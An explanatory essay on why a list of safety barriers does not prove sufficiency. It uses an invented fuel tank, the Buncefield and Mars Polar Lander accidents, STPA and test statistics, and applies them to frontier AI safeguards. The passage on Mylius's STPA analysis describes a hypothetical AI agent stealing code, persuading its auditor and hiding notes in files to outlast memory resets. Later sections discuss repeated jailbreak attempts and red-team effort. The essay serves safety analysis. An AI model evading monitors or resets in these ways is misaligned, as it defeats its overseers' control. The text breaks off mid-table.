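# Testing whether safety barriers are sufficient

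## What a list of safety barriers does and does not show

A safety barrier is a measure that prevents a hazard from causing harm or limits the harm. Chemical plants have relief valves, airliners have stall warnings, and developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) train their models to refuse certain requests. A safety analysis often ends with a list of the system's barriers. Even a complete and truthful list doesn't show that the barriers are sufficient, meaning that together they keep the risk within a stated limit.

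### A fuel tank and its barriers

In this invented example, a pipeline fills a tank with petrol, and about once in ten years a delivery runs too long and the tank begins to overfill. An alarm sounds when the level gets too high, and an operator responds by closing the inlet valve. If the operator does not, an automatic shut-off should close it. If that also fails, petrol runs over the rim, and a containment wall around the tank should hold it. The harm is petrol escaping beyond the wall. Each barrier has a probability of failure on demand of one in ten, meaning that it fails one time in ten when it is needed. The numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy.

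The accident itself happened on 11 December 2005, when Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot in England overflowed. The tank had an independent device to stop overfilling, but it failed to activate, according to the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE). A list of barriers written the day before would have correctly included that device. According to *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the investigators later recommended a high-integrity system against overfilling and a common method for assessing such systems. British guidance for the industry, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, has one appendix on analysing tank overflow and another on vapour clouds. The example leaves out vapour, which a wall built to hold liquid would not contain.

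A hazard is a condition or capability that can lead to harm, such as the petrol in the example. A route to harm is a sequence of events from the hazard to the harm. Here, the route runs from the overlong delivery to petrol on the far side of the wall. Hazard analysis is the systematic search for hazards, their routes to harm and the barriers on each route.

Sklet (2006), in *Safety barriers*, surveyed how different industries use the word "barrier" and found no common definition. Writers also say "defence", "protection layer" or "safety function"; engineers often say "control", and AI developers usually say "safeguard". Sklet broadly defines a barrier as any physical or non-physical means planned to prevent, control or mitigate accidents, but requires that it act directly on the course of events. Sklet calls things that only affect how well a barrier performs "risk influencing factors". A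 monthly test of the tank's alarm is therefore a risk influencing factor rather than a barrier, though it matters a good deal.

*Bow Ties in Risk Management*, a handbook from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) in New York, uses a stricter definition. A barrier must be able to do its job on its own and must be "effective, independent, and auditable", so a shut-off that does not work is not a barrier. An active barrier must also detect, decide and act, so an alarm that nobody answers does not qualify. The drawback of this definition is that anyone who labels a device a barrier on a diagram is asserting that it works and that it shares no weak point with the other barriers, perhaps without having checked either. The broader definition leaves both questions open.

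Most systems deliberately have several barriers so that the failure of one does not lead to harm. This approach, called defence in depth, comes from nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency's description, which Sklet reproduces, also includes measures to protect the barriers from damage and further measures to protect the public in case the barriers are not fully effective.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A claim is a statement that could turn out false, such as "the shut-off valve fails at most one time in ten". The evidence might be the valve's test record. The argument explains why those tests support the claim, and how this claim and others together support the conclusion that the tank is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes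 a safety case from a collection of relevant information or a checklist of good practice. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. The paper also reports the criticism that safety cases can give false assurance, and acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence of how well they work.

### The same structure in an AI assistant

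Suppose that anyone with an account can use an AI assistant, and that the underlying model is capable of helping someone make a dangerous weapon. That capability is the hazard. One route to harm is that a user asks for help, the assistant gives it, and the user acts on the answer. The developer has trained the model to refuse such requests. Separate programs called classifiers check what the user types and what the model writes, and block text they classify as forbidden. The developer also monitors accounts for suspicious patterns of use over days or weeks, and closes those it finds.

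The comparison with the tank is inexact in places. Monitoring may act only after some harmful answers have been sent, so it is more like the wall than the valve. Users can also reword a refused request and try again, whereas petrol does not adapt to the barriers around it.

The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch for a current system includes comparable measures: training to make the model harmless, and an AI monitor that flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. These measures describe the conditions of use, but the argument rests on the model's inability to cause serious harm even if it tried. Buhl and colleagues suggest that for much more capable models, developers could argue instead that effective safeguards are in place, in which case the argument would depend on the barriers.

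### Two pictures of barriers at work

A bow-tie diagram puts routes to harm and their barriers on one page. The knot is the "top event", the moment at which people lose control of the hazard, which for the tank is petrol coming over the rim. Lines run into the knot from the left, one for each threat that could cause the top event, and out to the right, one for each consequence. The operator's response and the shut-off are prevention barriers on the left, and the wall is a mitigation barrier on the right. Smaller branches can show what degrades a barrier and what keeps it in order. According to *Where did bowtie come from*, a page from the CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, the diagram began as a simplified fusion of fault trees, which trace an accident back to its causes, and event trees, which trace an event forward to its outcomes. The simplified diagram hides how events combine to cause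 harm. As CCPS explains, harm along a line requires a demand on a barrier *and* the failure of that barrier, while any *one* of the threats can cause the top event. CCPS also says that drawing a bow-tie is not a method for finding hazards. The team must find them first, and can lose important scenarios when it copies them into the diagram.

In the other picture, from the psychologist James Reason's *Human error* (2000), each layer of defence is like a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no harm unless the holes in many slices line up for a moment. Some holes are active failures, which are slips and violations by people in direct contact with the system. Others come from latent conditions, which are weaknesses that can remain for years after the decisions about design, staffing or procedures that caused them. *Good and bad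 reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the model to an evening in a pub in 1987, when the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin and Reason added the holes. It also reports objections to the model, including the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's view that it assumes independent barriers and some randomness in whether the holes line up. The drawing does suggest both assumptions, but they fit Reason's own example of Chernobyl badly because, on his account, the operators switched off successive safety systems, so one crew opened several holes.

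### Why the number of barriers is poor evidence

A list of safety barriers gives an inspector something to check, and comparing it with the routes to harm can reveal a route that has no barrier. Sklet notes that Norway's petroleum regulator requires companies to know which barriers they have and what each is meant to do. But a long list does not show that the barriers are sufficient.

Given the figures for the tank, one overfill in a thousand gets past all three barriers (1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10). The tank overfills once every ten years, so petrol escapes once in 10,000 years. If the tank instead had five barriers that each failed half the time, one overfill in 32 would get through, and petrol would escape about thirty times as often, even though the list of barriers is longer.

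The number of barriers also depends on who counts them. Rowe and Shaw's *Are You as Safe as You Think You Are?* describes what they found as consultants to the oil and gas industry. Companies would show flame detectors, a shutdown system and a water deluge as separate barriers, although a detector alone cannot shut down equipment or put out a fire. Two types of flame detector wired to the same control panel would look like two barriers, although a fault in the panel disables both. When the consultants merged component parts and items that depended on one another, the number of barriers on a single threat line fell in several cases from over ten to two or three. Some experienced engineers and managers said they now felt less assured of their facility's safety. Only the diagram had changed, so at least part of their earlier confidence must have come from the length of the list.

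Someone listing the tank's barriers could easily count the level gauge, the alarm, the written procedure, the operator's training and the closing of the valve as five, although together they amount to one. An AI developer could likewise list a usage policy, an account monitor and a team that reviews what the monitor flags, but the policy blocks nothing by itself, and the flags have no effect unless someone reads them.

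Rowe and Shaw rate barriers instead of counting them. They score each barrier for strength and readiness, divide by a score for how much depends on it, and add up the results along a line. In their worked example, three barriers against overpressure total about 43 points, while a single barrier against corrosion gets roughly 9, and they ask whether this can mean that the protection is more than four times as effective. Their doubt is reasonable, because the total still depends on the number of barriers. Any further barrier with a score above zero raises it, however weak the barrier is. In the tank example, a fourth barrier that fails nine times in ten would cut the frequency of escapes by only a tenth.

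Barriers also differ in importance. In *Using Bow Ties to Classify Barriers*, Travers and McCulloch separate a barrier's importance in preventing a major accident from its reliability, and observe that the two generally vary independently. A vital barrier can therefore be fragile, and a bare list doesn't distinguish it from a trivial one. Travers, a former deputy director at HSE, and McCulloch have also collected what chief executives tend to say after a disaster, including the standard reply "we have extensive systems and procedures".

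Adding barriers can make matters worse. Johansen's *Barriers and barrier management* summarises the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that barriers add complexity and have side effects. For instance, an automatic valve that closes too fast on a running pipeline can send a pressure surge back up the line. Perrow's argument is a reason not to assume that another barrier can only help, though it does not show that any particular barrier does net harm.

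### The argument that a list leaves out

Someone who moves from "these barriers exist" to "the system is safe enough" relies on four premises, usually without stating them:

1. The barriers cover every route from the hazard to harm.
2. Each barrier works when the system needs it.
3. The barriers do not fail together.
4. The remaining risk is within a justified limit.

The figure of one escape in 10,000 years assumes that the barriers cover every way petrol could escape. If the tank's floor also rusts through once in fifty years, only the wall can contain the leak, because the alarm and the shut-off act on the inlet valve. Petrol would then escape by this route once in 500 years, twenty times as often as by overfilling, and a study of overfilling alone would not show this.

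The argument accounts for performance by assuming that each barrier fails one time in ten. No barrier works every time, so the premise has to mean that each works as often as the argument assumes. Small errors in these failure rates compound. If each of the three barriers actually fails three times in ten, escapes after an overfill become 27 times as frequent, or about one every 370 years.

Multiplying the three figures is valid only if the failure of one barrier doesn't change the chances that the others will fail. A single level gauge that drives both the alarm and the shut-off would break that condition, because a stuck gauge would disable both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The risk would not be apparent from the control-room drawing, which would still show two barriers.

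Deciding whether the tank is safe enough takes a risk criterion as well as a correct figure. A risk criterion is a stated limit on the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with all barriers in place. An escape once in 10,000 years may be tolerable for one remote tank. But a company with a hundred such tanks should expect an escape about once a century, and a town downstream of them might reasonably want a lower risk.

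As worded, the premises about coverage and common failure are stricter than a careful argument needs. An analyst who knows about the shared gauge can include it in the calculation and may still find that the tank is within the limit. Analysts can weigh a known gap as a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt a step in the argument, but a gap that nobody has looked for adds nothing to the calculated risk.

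The premises also hold only for the use and setting that the analysis assumed. IChemE advises operators to account for the pumping rate and response time when setting alarm levels. If the depot later installs a faster pump without changing the alarm level, the operator has less time to reach the valve. The one-in-ten figure then no longer applies, even though every barrier on the list is still in place.

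## Whether the barriers cover every route to harm

A set of barriers covers a route to harm if at least one of them, working as designed, would stop or limit the harm on that route. Coverage is separate from performance, which is how reliably a barrier does the job it was designed for. However well it is built, the wall around the petrol tank can hold back only liquid. Spilled petrol also gives off vapour, and a vapour cloud can drift over the wall and ignite, as one did at Buncefield.

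In the tank example, petrol spills over the rim once in 1,000 years, and liquid escapes past the wall once in 10,000 years. If every spill also produces a dangerous cloud, clouds form ten times as often as liquid escapes. Rebuilding the wall so that it fails only once in 1,000 spills would cut liquid escapes to one in a million years but would not change how often clouds form.

Yang and Haugen (2014), in *A Fresh Look at Barriers from Alternative Perspectives on Risk*, follow Sklet in separating a barrier function, which is a job such as holding spilled liquid, from a barrier system, the equipment or people that do the job. In those terms, the tank lacks a barrier function, because nobody assigned any equipment or person to deal with vapour. The AI assistant could have a similar gap. Its classifiers check only text that passes through the developer's service, so improving them would not help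 if a thief copied the model and ran it on other computers.

### Searching from the design and from the harm

Process engineers often look for routes with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team who know the plant divide a drawing of it into sections and examine them one at a time. They state what should happen in a section, such as petrol flowing into the tank at a set rate. They then identify possible deviations by combining quantities like flow, level and pressure with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". They find the overlong delivery by considering "more level", and petrol running back out of the tank through a broken inlet pipe by considering "reverse flow". For each deviation, they record the possible causes, the consequences, the barriers that already apply and any that the plant still needs.

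The guide words prompt people to discuss deviations that nobody would otherwise have raised, but they apply only to what the drawing shows and to the quantities the team has chosen. A team that studies flow and level in the pipework may never discuss the tank's rusting floor, which was the source of most escapes in the earlier example.

A fault tree starts from the harm. The analyst writes the harm at the top and asks what could directly cause it, then asks the same about each cause, and stops at events simple enough to need no further explanation. An OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own, and an AND gate joins causes that have to occur together. With "petrol outside the wall" at the top, the tree for the tank gives two combinations of events:

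- The delivery runs too long, the operator does not respond, the shut-off fails and the wall leaks.
- The floor rusts through and the wall leaks.

The shorter combination clearly shows that a floor leak has to get past only one barrier, while an overfill has to get past three. But a fault tree contains only causes of the event at the top. If an analyst chooses "liquid petrol outside the wall" as that event, the tree will not include the vapour cloud, however carefully they work downwards.

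### Mars Polar Lander

In another common search, failure modes and effects analysis, analysts consider how each component could fail and what would happen if it did. They can find every route to harm this way only if harm always requires a component to fail. NASA's Mars Polar Lander is a good test of whether it does.

Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, and nobody heard from it again. The project had a tight budget and had decided against transmitting data during the descent, so investigators had to reason from the design and from tests. The *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a board that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory appointed, considers 33 possible failures and judges seven plausible. The board found compelling evidence for one of the seven, a premature shutdown of the descent engines.

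According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown, and a touchdown signal caused the computer to shut off the engines. The legs unfolded while the lander was still on its parachute, and unfolding them could trip the sensors. The software did not clear the false signal. At an altitude of 40 metres, it began to act on touchdown signals, and the false one probably caused it to shut off the engines. The lander would then have hit the ground at 22 metres per second, according to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's. When engineers later tested the similar lander planned for 2001, the sensors tripped in four out of five leg deployments, as Spaceflight Now reported.

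It is hard to say which component failed. Engineers already knew that the sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded, and the engines would only have responded to a command. According to NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001), neither the software specification nor the test plans required anyone to verify that such signals would do no harm. Dr. Dobb's gives a slightly different account, in which the software was required to ignore false signals but the requirement did not describe them. The software did not behave as intended, according to JPL, but it may have met its written requirements. If the board is right about the cause, the case shows that harm can occur without any part breaking or wearing out, but it is weaker evidence that everything worked.

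Established methods can also find a route to harm, as a fault tree did for Mars Polar Lander. Before launch, the project had analysed component failures from the bottom up but had made no formal fault tree of the whole system. After NASA lost the lander's sister craft, Mars Climate Orbiter, in September 1999, JPL assembled more than 50 senior experts, who built a fault tree for the landing that included a premature touchdown signal. The experts had no concerns after Lockheed Martin, the prime contractor, described how it had designed and tested the software. According to *Testimony of Thomas Young*, a statement to Congress by the chairman of a separate review, the sensors were wired incorrectly during the system test because of a design error, and nobody repeated the test with the correct wiring.

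The experts had found the route and believed that a barrier covered it, but the barrier did not exist. Listing a barrier for each route in a table is therefore not enough to establish coverage. Someone also has to check that each barrier exists and can act on its route.

### STPA step by step

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. It identifies commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances, whether or not anything has broken. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four stages, which also work for the tank.

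The analysts begin by identifying losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders find unacceptable, and the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under the worst conditions, so the hazard here would be an overfull tank rather than the petrol itself. For each hazard, the analysts write a constraint that rules it out, such as that the petrol must not rise above the rim.

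Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram that shows who or what gives commands to what, and what information comes back. The operator commands the inlet valve, and the gauge shows the operator the level. A manager, who would not appear in a drawing of the pipework, gives the operator a delivery schedule.

At the third stage, the analysts check each command in the diagram for four ways it could be unsafe. The table shows these checks for the tank's valve and for an example from Mylius, in which staff can shut down an AI agent that might be stealing data.

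| Type of unsafe control action | Operator closes the inlet valve | Staff shut down the AI agent (Mylius) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives the command | The valve stays open as the tank overfills | The agent keeps running while it steals data |
| The command itself causes a hazard | The valve closes too fast and a pressure surge damages the pipeline | Staff shut down an agent that has stolen nothing |
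| The command comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The valve closes after petrol has reached the rim | Staff delay the shutdown after an attempted theft |
| The command lasts for the wrong time | The operator stops turning the valve before it has fully closed | The agent stays off long after staff have dealt with the problem |

Mars Polar Lander's engine shut-off would appear in the third row, as a command that came 40 metres too early. An analyst could list it there without imagining a fault in the sensors or the engines.

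In the last stage, analysts work out how each unsafe command could come about. These explanations are called loss scenarios. The operator might close the valve late because the gauge has stuck, because the manager wants the delivery finished, or because the depot has installed a faster pump and the operator still relies on the old filling time. In STPA, the operator's understanding of the tank is called a process model, and an outdated one can cause an overfill even when every device works. Yang and Haugen apply the same thinking to the barriers themselves. They look for technical faults, missing information, wrong process models and disturbances outside the range that the designers expected.

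### STPA applied to frontier AI

Mylius took a scenario from *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, which Korbak and colleagues published in 2025. An AI company uses a language model as an agent that writes code and runs experiments, but does not know whether it can trust the agent. The danger is that the agent will send secret code out of the company. A weaker but trusted model and a second copy of the agent check its work for anything suspicious, and a human auditor inspects what they flag. Software around the agent also resets its memory.

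To keep the demonstration short, Mylius concentrated on one of six losses and one of 18 hazards, and turned four unsafe control actions into loss scenarios:

- Staff detect an attempted theft but delay the shutdown, because the company wants to finish urgent research and the security staff lack the authority to insist.
- A bug stops the memory reset from working, and no check reveals that the agent still remembers.
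- The agent persuades the auditor to approve malicious work, which is easier if the same auditor always deals with it.
- The agent hides notes in files that it has permission to edit, and so carries information past each memory reset.

Only the bug is an ordinary technical fault. The hidden notes would survive even a memory reset that worked perfectly, so blocking that route requires a different barrier, such as a check on patterns of small edits.

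Mylius says that the earlier sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and that it would give more assurance if it addressed the causes that STPA made explicit. The paper does not compare the two analyses item by item, so it is unclear how many of the four scenarios were entirely missing from the sketch. The paper also has no comparison group, and another careful reader with the same amount of time and no formal method might have found some of the scenarios. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might do as well.

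Mylius cites some evidence from practice. In a pilot at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and correcting these early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This judgement was made with hindsight, and one of the pilot's two authors also co-wrote the STPA handbook. Still, if the judgement is even roughly right, five months of part-time work is a small effort for that benefit.

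A systematic method is useful partly because outsiders can check which questions the analysts asked. According to Mylius, the safety frameworks of frontier AI developers in 2025 mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but none described a systematic way of identifying hazards. Outsiders can't tell from a workshop's results which questions nobody asked. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) leaves a record of the questions and links each unsafe command to the hazards and losses that could follow. When the system changes, analysts can see which parts of the search to repeat.

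### Starting from hazards and covering the whole life of the system

Mylius's analysis leaves out everything that happens before the company puts the agent to work. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that safety cases for frontier AI in general concentrate too much on deployment. In their view, such a safety case tends to argue that a model is safe because the developer tested it near release and found nothing wrong. They contrast this with aircraft engines, where safety depends on decisions throughout development and a bird-strike test is only one step.

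Feakins and colleagues recommend that the developer first describe the system and its setting and identify the hazards. The developer then removes the hazards that it can, reduces the risk from the others and documents what remains. The safety case begins with development and stays in use until the developer retires the system.

For a model that can explain how to make dangerous weapons, this approach includes an earlier barrier, filtering the training data, which the developer can use before having to rely on refusals and classifiers. Feakins and colleagues accept that filtering cannot remove the hazard completely because there is too much data. The longer view also includes more routes to harm. If a model could do harm during training or testing, an argument about public release does not cover that route.

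Feakins and colleagues also question advocates' argument that safety cases for AI can be trusted because safety cases have a long record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. That record gives little reason to trust the AI versions if they leave out the hazard analysis and continuing updates those industries rely on. The objection seems right, but a narrower safety case could still be useful for a single decision about release.

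The worked example from Feakins and colleagues shows how much depends on which hazardous events are listed. It supports the claim that a system will not lead to catastrophe by examining two such events. One concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing different ones. For each event, the example sets out measures for development, deployment and the period afterwards. Feakins and colleagues offer the two events as illustrations. They say it is still unclear which events a developer should include, and they ask who should decide. They also discuss an earlier proposal that counts only harms on the scale of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths, which could exclude much psychological harm from the outset.

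### Estimating how many routes the search has missed

Analysts cannot prove that a search has found every route to harm. In STPA, they can at least check that they have asked all four questions about every command in their diagram, which makes 96 questions for 24 commands. But they will not ask about a command that is missing from the diagram, and they could prove the diagram complete only by checking it against another complete description of the system.

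Separate teams can use capture-recapture, a method from ecology, to estimate how much they have missed. A researcher catches and marks some animals, releases them and later catches a second group. If most of the second group have marks, the first catch probably included most of the population.

Suppose that two teams search the same system without consulting each other. Team A finds 20 routes, Team B finds 15, and 12 of the routes are on both lists. Together the teams know of 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 routes. Team A found 12 of Team B's 15, or 80 per cent. If Team B's list is a fair sample of all the routes, Team A probably found about 80 per cent of the total as well, which puts the total at 20 ÷ 0.8 = 25. The general formula gives the same answer:

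estimated total = (A's routes × B's routes) ÷ routes in common = (20 × 15) ÷ 12 = 25

About two routes would then be missing from both lists. With numbers this small, the estimate is sensitive to how people match the lists. If two of the 12 matches turn out to be pairs of different routes, only ten routes are shared. The teams then know of 25 routes, the estimated total rises to 30, and the number missing goes from two to five. The estimate also counts every route equally, whether a missing route is a harmless oddity or the tank's rusting floor.

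The calculation assumes that a route on one team's list is no more likely than any other to be on the other team's list. In practice some routes are easier to find, and both teams tend to find those. The overlap is then larger than chance would produce, and the estimate is too low. In the extreme case, there are routes that neither team could have found. For example, a system might have 35 routes, ten of which involve corrosion or vapour. Both teams overlook those ten because they work from the same pipework drawing. Their lists still contain 20 and 15 routes with 12 in common, so the formula still gives 25, and nothing in the lists would reveal the other ten.

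The estimate can also be too high. If one team looks mainly at equipment and the other mainly at staff, they will find few of the same routes, even if together they find nearly all of them. The formula also assumes a fixed number of routes, which is more reasonable for a tank than for an AI assistant, whose users keep inventing new ways to phrase a forbidden request.

Teams with different training, methods and source material are less likely to share blind spots. Outside reviewers, such as those who examined Google DeepMind's safety case, may therefore help, though their lists will share a gap with the developer's if they work only from the developer's description of the system. Mylius suggests that language models could do part of the analysis, which would make a second search much less work. But two runs of the same model would be a poor substitute for two teams because they would probably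 miss many of the same routes.

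## Whether each barrier works when needed

Even if every known route has a barrier, an analyst still has to find out how well each barrier works. The tank calculation assumed that each barrier fails one time in ten. An operator would need a reason to believe that figure, and would first have to decide what counts as a failure.

Sklet recommends describing a barrier's performance along five dimensions:

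- Effectiveness is how well the barrier does its job when it operates. A shut-off valve that closes but leaks internally has lost some of its effectiveness.
- Reliability is the chance that the barrier operates when the system needs it. The leaking valve may still be perfectly reliable, because it closes every time.
- Response time runs from the first deviation to the moment the barrier has done its job. For a system that drenches a fire, Sklet counts the time until the specified amount of water arrives, even if the fire is still burning.
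- Robustness is the ability to keep working in the conditions of the accident itself, such as intense heat.
- The trigger is the event that sets the barrier off. An alarm needs one, but a wall is always in place.

Probability of failure on demand is a measure of reliability. If a tank has needed its shut-off valve 30 times and the valve has stayed open three times, the observed figure is one in ten. But if the valve closed only after petrol had reached the rim on six of the other 27 occasions, counting those as failures triples the figure to nine in 30.

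The international standard IEC 61511, whose table Sklet reproduces, sorts automatic safety systems into four integrity levels by their average probability of failure on demand. Level 1 covers probabilities from one in 100 to just under one in ten. Each further level is ten times stricter, and level 4 ends at one in 100,000. The tank's shut-off just misses level 1 because its probability of failure is exactly one in ten. Such a figure may describe a device when it was new or after years on a particular site. Sklet reports that a European project, ARAMIS, distinguished a "design" level of confidence from an "operational" one, which can be lower if an audit finds problems in how the site manages safety.

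### Four states of a barrier at Buncefield

Four claims about a barrier are easy to confuse: that it has been specified, that it has been installed, that it is in working order, and that it is effective against the demand it actually faces. A drawing or a safety report is evidence only that the barrier has been specified. Establishing the other three requires inspecting and testing the equipment and knowing what it must do in an accident.

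The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield* gives the fullest account of how the safety barriers failed at the Buncefield depot. It is a joint report by HSE and the Environment Agency, which together regulate major accident hazards in England and Wales. A pipeline began delivering petrol to Tank 912 on the evening of 10 December 2005. At 03:05 the tank's gauge stuck. At 05:37 petrol began to spill from vents in the roof, and a vapour cloud spread to about 360 metres across. At 06:01 someone pressed the fire alarm, which also started the firewater pump. A spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion and fire injured more than 40 people but killed nobody.

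The gauge supplied the level to a screen in the control room and to three alarms, each set higher than the last. It had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August, or about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again. At other times they called out the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, but nobody established why it kept sticking. The 14 incidents were missing from the defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge failed. When it stuck for the last time, the reading stayed below all three alarm levels, so the alarms could not have sounded even if they were working.

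Even if the alarm had worked, supervisors would have had to respond quickly. They could view only one tank fully at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of four others. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge, so space that would have taken an hour to fill took about 37 minutes. Supervisors could not stop this pipeline directly from the control room, and one of the few ways to stop it was to telephone another terminal. The screen showed a red emergency stop button for the tank valves, but nobody had ever fitted the function into the system, so the button had reached only the first of the four states. A number of the supervisors did not know the function was missing.

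An independent high-level switch, set above the alarm levels, was supposed to close the pipeline valves and sound a final alarm when the tank's floating lid rose far enough to lift a weight. Staff could test the switch by raising a lever, which had the same effect as the lid lifting the weight. They then had to return the lever to the horizontal, because the switch could not operate if the lever sat any lower. The lower position was useful only on tanks that needed a low-level warning, which Tank 912 did not.

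A padlock was meant to hold the lever in place. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had not made the padlock's importance clear, and Motherwell's staff apparently thought it was there to prevent tampering and left it off. Without the padlock, a routine test could show that the switch worked but leave it unable to work afterwards. After the accident, TAV added a pin that stops the lever from dropping.

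The containment walls had to hold fuel, foam and firefighting water during a fire that lasted five days. The concrete generally performed well, but the walls leaked at the joints and where pipes passed through them. Three of the walled enclosures had no waterstops, which are seals built into the joints, and the fire badly damaged the sealant. Another enclosure also stood in burning fuel, but it had metal waterstops and did not leak significantly. This suggests that the first three were not robust enough and that a known design would have made them so, although the comparison was not a controlled experiment.

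The operator had stated in its safety report that the walls met industry codes. Staff had seen joints leaking before the accident, and some of those leaks were still unrepaired. At the neighbouring site, the original specification for one enclosure called for a liquid-retaining structure, but the builders left out the waterstops.

Independent auditors had visited the depot. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, the auditing focused on whether a management system was in place, and did not check whether anyone used it or whether it worked. Auditors who work this way can approve a site where every barrier is specified but several do not work.

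### What a clean test record can prove

Suppose staff test a shut-off properly and it works every time. If the device fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5 per cent when p is 1 per cent and n is 300. A less reliable device would be even less likely to pass all 300 tests, so an engineer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the device fails no more than about one time in 100. Dividing three by the number of failure-free tests gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

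Doctors use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, warns that "zero events detected" does not show that a treatment is harmless. It recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm.

Stricter targets require many more tests. Supporting a failure rate of at most one in ten takes about 30 tests without a failure, or two and a half years of monthly testing. A limit of one in 100 takes about 300 tests, or 25 years, and a limit of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests, or 2,500 years. A single failure in 300 tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. A company with a hundred identical shut-offs can pool the results and reach 30,000 tests in 25 years, provided the devices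 really are alike and staff at all the sites maintain them equally well. For the strictest targets, engineers usually also need other evidence, such as tests of individual components and an analysis of how each could fail.

All these figures also depend on the assumption that a test resembles a real demand. Raising the lever on Tank 912's switch tested the alarm circuit, but not the floating lid or the weight that the lid had to lift. The test could not have revealed a fault in those parts, however many times staff repeated it.

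### When someone is trying to get past the barrier

The calculation treats demands as random events that arrive one at a time, but a user who wants a forbidden answer from an AI assistant can keep asking. If each independent attempt has a 1 per cent chance of getting past the barriers, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to a clean test record, so a developer could run 300 tests without a failure and still have barriers that a user would probably get past in 300 attempts.

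Real attempts aren't independent, so the 95 per cent could be too high or too low. Someone who repeats nearly the same request may fail for the same reason every time, but people who learn from each refusal may improve and can then tell others what worked. If the developer limits tries by closing each account after ten attempts, the chance of success per account is about 10 per cent, and the protection depends largely on how hard it is to open another.

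For these reasons, the failure rate per request is a poor measure on its own of how well a safeguard resists misuse. It is more useful to measure how much time, skill or money someone needs to get past it.

### A safety case built on effort

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through an argument of this kind for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could, without safeguards, give real help to someone attempting large-scale harm. The developer has to show that the safeguards keep the expected harm below a threshold, because it cannot argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous.

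The people of concern are novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An "attempt" is a project on which a novice spends more than two weeks. The safeguards include refusal training, classifiers, identity checks and account closures. The developer also pays people to report weaknesses and updates its models every 24 hours to address the ones it learns about.

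The first step is to measure how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. A red team, paid to get past the safeguards, then tries to obtain useful answers. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is as helpful as the unprotected model's answer. Each red-team member's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent evading the safeguards.

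The test depends heavily on the red team trying hard. Clymer and colleagues recommend hiring people for their proven skill, paying bonuses for success and excluding anyone who holds shares in the developer. They also let the team choose the easiest requests first. A real novice could not do this, so the test probably overstates what a novice can get.

The developer tests account closures separately, because repeated bans would leave the red team little time to test anything else. Red team members keep their accounts, but each time the system would have banned them, the developer adds time to their score. A second team finds out how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks. Some methods are illegal, so experts estimate how much those would help.

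The developer next estimates time-cost curves, which relate the time a novice spends to the chance of success. One curve is for a world without the assistant, and another is for the assistant without safeguards. The developer then uses the red team's results to lengthen the times on the second curve. Suppose a novice with the unprotected assistant would have a 2 per cent chance of success after 30 days. If getting the same answers past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice would reach a 2 per cent chance after 90 days.

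Whether this delay prevents harm depends on how long people persist. The "uplift model" in the safety case combines the curves with an estimated distribution of persistence:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × average chance of success × damage per success

The uplift is the expected harm with the protected assistant minus the expected harm with no assistant. In this invented example, 100 people a year make an attempt. Eighty give up after 30 days and 20 after 90 days. The numbers are unrealistically large to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

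| Situation | Chance of success after 30 days | Chance of success after 90 days | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 1% | 0.2 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 2% | 10% | 3.6 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0% | 2% | 0.4 |

The safeguards prevent 3.2 of the 3.6 successes, and the uplift is 0.2 successes a year. If 40 of the 100 people persist for 90 days instead of 20, the uplift doubles to 0.4, even though the red team's results are the same.

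### Which inputs the developer can measure

Only part of the calculation comes directly from tests of the safeguards.

| Input | Source | Measured or judged |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to get answers past the safeguards | Red team | Measured, then extrapolated |
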